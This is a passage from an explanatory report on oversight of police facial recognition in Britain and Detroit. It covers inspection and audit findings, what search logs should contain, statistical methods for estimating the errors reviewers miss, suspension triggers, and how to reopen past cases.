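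Inspectors found that some investigators treated facial recognition matches as evidence and acted on them without further enquiries. According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators understood the technology's limits least and were more likely to request searches. In a Home Office survey published alongside the inspection, nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that some pictures were poor, including blurred photographs and frames with several faces.

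Forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from these searches. They are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC gives the police chiefs' own figures on how many did:

| Result of the 1% audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Had an auditor who could not open the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
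| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The rows cover all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, and only 12 of those forces could show that they had done the minimum.

The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. This doesn't clear the software, because many forces did not keep the records needed to trace each wrongful arrest back to the search, the threshold and the list of candidates. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against police facial recognition, points out that a person could become a suspect without any documented reason.

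The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy on these searches, and the College of Policing should have reviewed the training. The Home Office should also consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, police chiefs should decide what data forces must collect on results, and the government should set up independent oversight and a new national search system.

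The Home Office plans to offer forces the new algorithm during 2027, possibly before those forces start collecting data on outcomes. If so, nobody will be able to compare wrongful arrests before and after the change. Forces could avoid this by recording outcomes now, even in a simple spreadsheet.

### What a log must contain

A log should let somebody who was not there reconstruct the decision.

| Entry | What to keep for a face search | What an auditor can find out |
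|---|---|---|
| Input | The picture as submitted, its source and any editing | Whether it was good enough to search |
| Output | All the candidates and their scores, or a note that there were none | Whom else the operator could have chosen |
| Threshold | The setting and the software version | Which cases a bad setting affected |
| Reviewer | Who checked the result, and for how long | Whether they had the training and the time |
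| Reasons | Features compared, and enquiries that did not rely on the face | Whether anything else supported the match |
| Action | What officers did, when and in which force | Who bore the consequences |
| Later correction | An alibi, a release without charge or a successful complaint | Whether the decision was wrong, and why |

The software can fill in the first three rows and the times. The reviewer has to write the reasons, and should do so before anyone acts, because a reviewer who writes them after an arrest is likely to defend the arrest. People should be able to add to an entry but not overwrite it.

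The last row is the hardest to complete because the correction often comes weeks later and from somebody else. Thames Valley Police ran the search that led to Alvi Choudhury, but a different force arrested him. Each search therefore needs a reference number that stays with the case, and the second force has to send the result back. Otherwise the operator who accepted the match may never learn that it was wrong.

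The log also endangers the people in it, since it lists everyone who has ever resembled a suspect. Inspectors found that some custody photographs the police should have deleted were still available for searches, so forces may not delete logs on time either. Only auditors, courts and the parties to a case should have access, and each entry needs a deletion date. Early deletion protects the people listed, but it may destroy evidence that one of them needs for a complaint. A sensible compromise is to keep entries that led to action for as long as anyone can challenge that action, and to delete the others much sooner.

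### Signs that reviewers are losing control

An override rate cannot by itself distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, as the earlier example with three groups of reviewers showed. A better indicator for face searches is the share of arrests made after an officer had completed an enquiry that did not rely on the face. If that share falls from 90% to 60%, officers have probably begun to treat matches as evidence, regardless of the policy.

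Differences between operators can also reveal mistakes if the agency assigns cases at random. Suppose two operators each examine 200 candidate lists, and one accepts a match from 20 lists while the other accepts a match from 60. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, so at least one operator must be making many mistakes. The figures don't show which one, and a manager who tells both to aim for 40 could make the better operator worse.

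Managers should also look at how the time spent on each check changes during a shift, and whether different cases have identical written reasons. Both signs can have innocent explanations, since some cases are easy and a standard phrase may be the clearest way to describe a common problem. The signs justify reviewing the cases, but they are a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

### Estimating the errors that reviewers miss

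None of these indicators counts the errors that get past a reviewer. One way to estimate their number is to plant test cases with known answers among the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage X-rays.

Suppose that in one month operators correctly reject 90 real false matches and also catch 45 of 60 planted ones. Their catch rate, d, is 75%. If they are equally good at catching real ones, the 90 are three-quarters of the total, so there were 120 false matches and 30 got through. In general, where R is the number of real false matches they rejected,

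missed errors = R × (1 − d) / d

Sixty test cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%, which puts the number missed between 17 and 53. The planted cases must also be as hard as the real ones. If operators catch 75% of the planted mismatches but only half of the real ones, 90 errors got through instead of 30. The agency should therefore take its test cases from past mistakes and near misses.

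Planted matches can also test whether investigators treat a match as evidence. An investigator receives a planted match and enters the next step they would take. If they enter "arrest", the software reveals the test before anyone leaves the building. Staff should know that tests happen, and managers should use the results mainly for training, because people who fear punishment will focus on spotting the tests.

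Other systems need different tests. A child-protection hotline can reuse an old report with the details changed. An emergency centre can have actors phone in, but each test call ties up a handler a real caller may need. If the centre tests only during quiet hours, it will measure its handlers only when they perform best.

The other method is blind re-review, in which a second person judges a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decision. The sample must include outputs the first reviewer rejected, or it will miss wrongful rejections. The overlap between the two reviews gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same 500 matches. The first finds 40 false ones. The second finds 36, of which the first also caught 30, or 83%. If the first reviewer caught 83%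 of all the false matches, there were about 48. The reviewers found 46 between them, so both missed about two.

This estimate, like the earlier arithmetic for a second reviewer, fails when the same lookalikes convince both people. If the sample also contained 20 such lookalikes, the estimate would still be 48, but the true number would be 68. Only evidence that does not depend on the face can reveal those 20. The auditor should therefore take a small random sample of accepted matches, read the whole investigation file for each, and check whether records or witnesses later placed the person at the scene.

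Auditors could turn the national 1% audit into a blind re-review with little extra work by comparing the faces before reading the decision. The sample is too small in some forces, though. Several made fewer than 1,000 searches in a year, so their auditors need to open at most ten files. If 2% of searches had a serious fault, there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten files contained one. With 150 files, that chance falls to 5%.

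### Why Essex stopped

Good records can still miss a fault. Essex Police's assessment of its live facial recognition reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Yet the force paused deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* says the pause followed a University of Cambridge study that found racial bias in the technology.

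The force's figure and the study can both be right. One false match is too few to compare error rates between groups. Live systems also delete faces that raise no alert, so a force cannot tell from its records whether the cameras recognise wanted people from one group more often than those from another. A test with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, can measure this. A force should repeat such a test from time to time with its own cameras and threshold, even if its records contain almost no errors.

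Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* includes the force's later statement about revised procedures and a return to deployment. Essex deserves credit for pausing without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

### Inspection from outside

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited five police operations that use facial recognition: Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent together. The police agreed to the audits, in which ICO staff read policies, interviewed officers, inspected records and watched demonstrations. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes the results as mixed. Forces generally had a documented legal basis for using facial recognition, but needed to improve senior oversight, record-keeping and checks for accuracy and bias. Compliance was generally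 better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, although live use attracts more public controversy.

The ICO made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

A later audit of the Metropolitan Police produced 29 more recommendations, including three urgent ones, all about retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's data protection officer appeared "detached from the oversight and management" of those searches. The ICO still rated them "reasonable". That rating measures whether a force has procedures for complying with data protection law, so it doesn't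 show how often officers arrest the wrong person.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* also reported results, counting 81 positive matches or verifications in 4,006 searches, or about 2%. Such results are more useful for deciding whether a tool is worth having, although a positive match is only a lead and may be wrong.

Outside inspectors can compare forces, and they have less to lose from bad news than the people who bought the system. But they are slow. The inspectorate reported more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database search, and the last deadlines it set are at the end of 2027. Inspectors also depend on the records that forces keep. They have aims of their own too, and an earlier report by the same inspectorate had urged forces to search more often.

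Internal monitoring can reveal a problem within days, but the English audit figures show that it easily lapses when nobody checks. Internal and outside monitoring can each make up for part of the other's weakness, so staff inside the agency should run the planted tests and re-reviews, and an outside body should regularly repeat a random sample of their work. If the outside body disagrees with the internal auditor on 15 of 100 files, nobody should rely on the agency's published error rate until someone has explained the difference.

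### What Detroit's nine searches prove

Detroit is the best-known example of a police department that changed its rules after serious mistakes. After facial recognition searches, its officers wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. In Williams's case, police showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video, so she was comparing pictures, as the software had.

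Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone, or of a match followed by a photo line-up. They may not hold the line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. This second rule is valuable because a witness who sees a lookalike's face may begin to remember it as the culprit's. The city also agreed to train officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

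Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The settlement cannot explain the whole fall, because it came halfway through 2024 and the police chief had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. Violent crime also fell, but by much less.

Fewer searches expose fewer people to a wrong match, which is a gain, but the counts cannot show that each search became safer. At least one of the 100 searches in 2023 led to a wrongful arrest. If the risk had stayed at 1% per search, there would have been a 91% chance of no wrongful arrest from nine searches. A year without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the new rules on evidence work.

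The counts also omit the crimes for which police would once have run a search. Suppose one search in five had helped solve a case. The fall from 100 searches to nine would then have meant about 18 fewer solved cases a year, which matters a great deal to the victims but would barely change the overall figures in a city with thousands of violent crimes. If detectives found the same suspects in other ways, the loss would be close to zero. To find out, the department would have to list the cases that would have qualified for a search in 2023 and record whether police identified a suspect in each one and how long it took. It would also need to check whether detectives had asked another agency to run searches on their behalf.

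British police make about 300 times as many searches per resident as Detroit police did in 2025. Rules like Detroit's would therefore cost them more but could also prevent more wrongful arrests.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Before launching a tool, an agency should decide under what conditions it will suspend it, because once staff depend on the tool, they can find a reason to keep using it after almost any failure. The agency should also specify who can stop which uses of the tool.

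| Event | Who can stop it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A match or score looks wrong | Any reviewer | Action in that case |
| Several false alerts close together, or a camera fault | The officer in charge on site | That deployment |
| A wrongful arrest, or a missed audit | A senior official who does not run investigations | The tool throughout the agency |
| Evidence of serious bias, or an untested software change | An outside regulator | The same version everywhere |

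Numerical limits have to allow for chance. Suppose a force averages two false alerts a month. If it suspends the system whenever there are four or more in a month, it will do so about once every seven months even if nothing has changed. With a limit of six, this happens about once in five years. If the true rate triples, the force will on average reach the higher limit within two months. A single wrongful arrest is serious enough to justify a pause until the force finds the cause, even if the cause turns out to be a reviewer's mistake.

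The table includes the missed audit because permission to use a tool should expire unless somebody renews it with evidence. At present, a force that misses an audit can keep using the tool. Under an expiry rule, the seven English and Welsh forces without an auditor would have had to appoint one or stop searching.

Restarting a tool should be harder than stopping it, and the people who want its results should not decide alone whether to restart it. When police chiefs returned to a lower threshold in 2024, an independent person with the test results could still have agreed, but would have had to give a reason other than the number of leads.

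In November 2026 the British government announced plans for an independent body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the body will oversee current and future technologies. Parliament has not yet passed the law. "Deployments" usually means live cameras, so the wording of the bill will affect whether the body can also pause retrospective searches, where the ICO and the inspectorate found many of the problems.

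An agency that suspends a system also has to fix what allowed the failure. From March 2023, Metropolitan Police staff used an unapproved platform to share information about suspected shoplifters. The force suspended it in September 2024 and brought it back in January 2026, with training, contractual controls and a data protection assessment. The ICO still issued a binding enforcement notice, because the force had not fixed the wider weakness that let staff adopt outside technology without approval.

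### Reopening old decisions

Suspending a tool protects only the people it has not yet affected. The agency must also use its log to find each decision made with the faulty version or setting. It should first review the cases of people who are in custody or who were left without protection because of a low score, then open prosecutions, then convictions, and finally records still on file. If Spain found that a version of VioGén had underrated danger, police would need to reassess women with active cases first, while they could still prevent an attack.

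A review of past face searches can start by running the old pictures through better software, which takes little effort. If the new software doesn't return the person police arrested, somebody should read the case file urgently. If it does, the match may still be wrong, because both programs match faces by likeness. So a reviewer also has to read every file in which the match was the main evidence. Where doubt remains, prosecutors should tell the defence, even if the defendant pleaded guilty.

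### Keeping the skill to work without it

Staff need a way to work while the system is suspended. HMICFRS credits face searches with reducing the need for routine media appeals, in which police publish a picture and ask who it is. A force that suspends face searches will need those appeals again, and staff who know how to run them. Appeals carry a similar risk, since a member of the public can also mistake a lookalike for the culprit, and many more people see the picture.

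A child-protection hotline can maintain its staff's skills by withholding the score in one in 20 cases, chosen at random. Managers can also use these cases as a permanent comparison group to see whether the benefit found in the trial has lasted. Families in these cases lose whatever benefit the score brings, so the share should be small, and the agency should stop withholding the score if the difference between the groups becomes large. Emergency call handlers can practise on recorded calls instead, without risk to a caller.

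Managers should also rehearse a complete shutdown on a simulated shift at least once a year and measure how long the queue gets. If the control room needs three more handlers to cope without its software, the suspension plan has to list who will come in.
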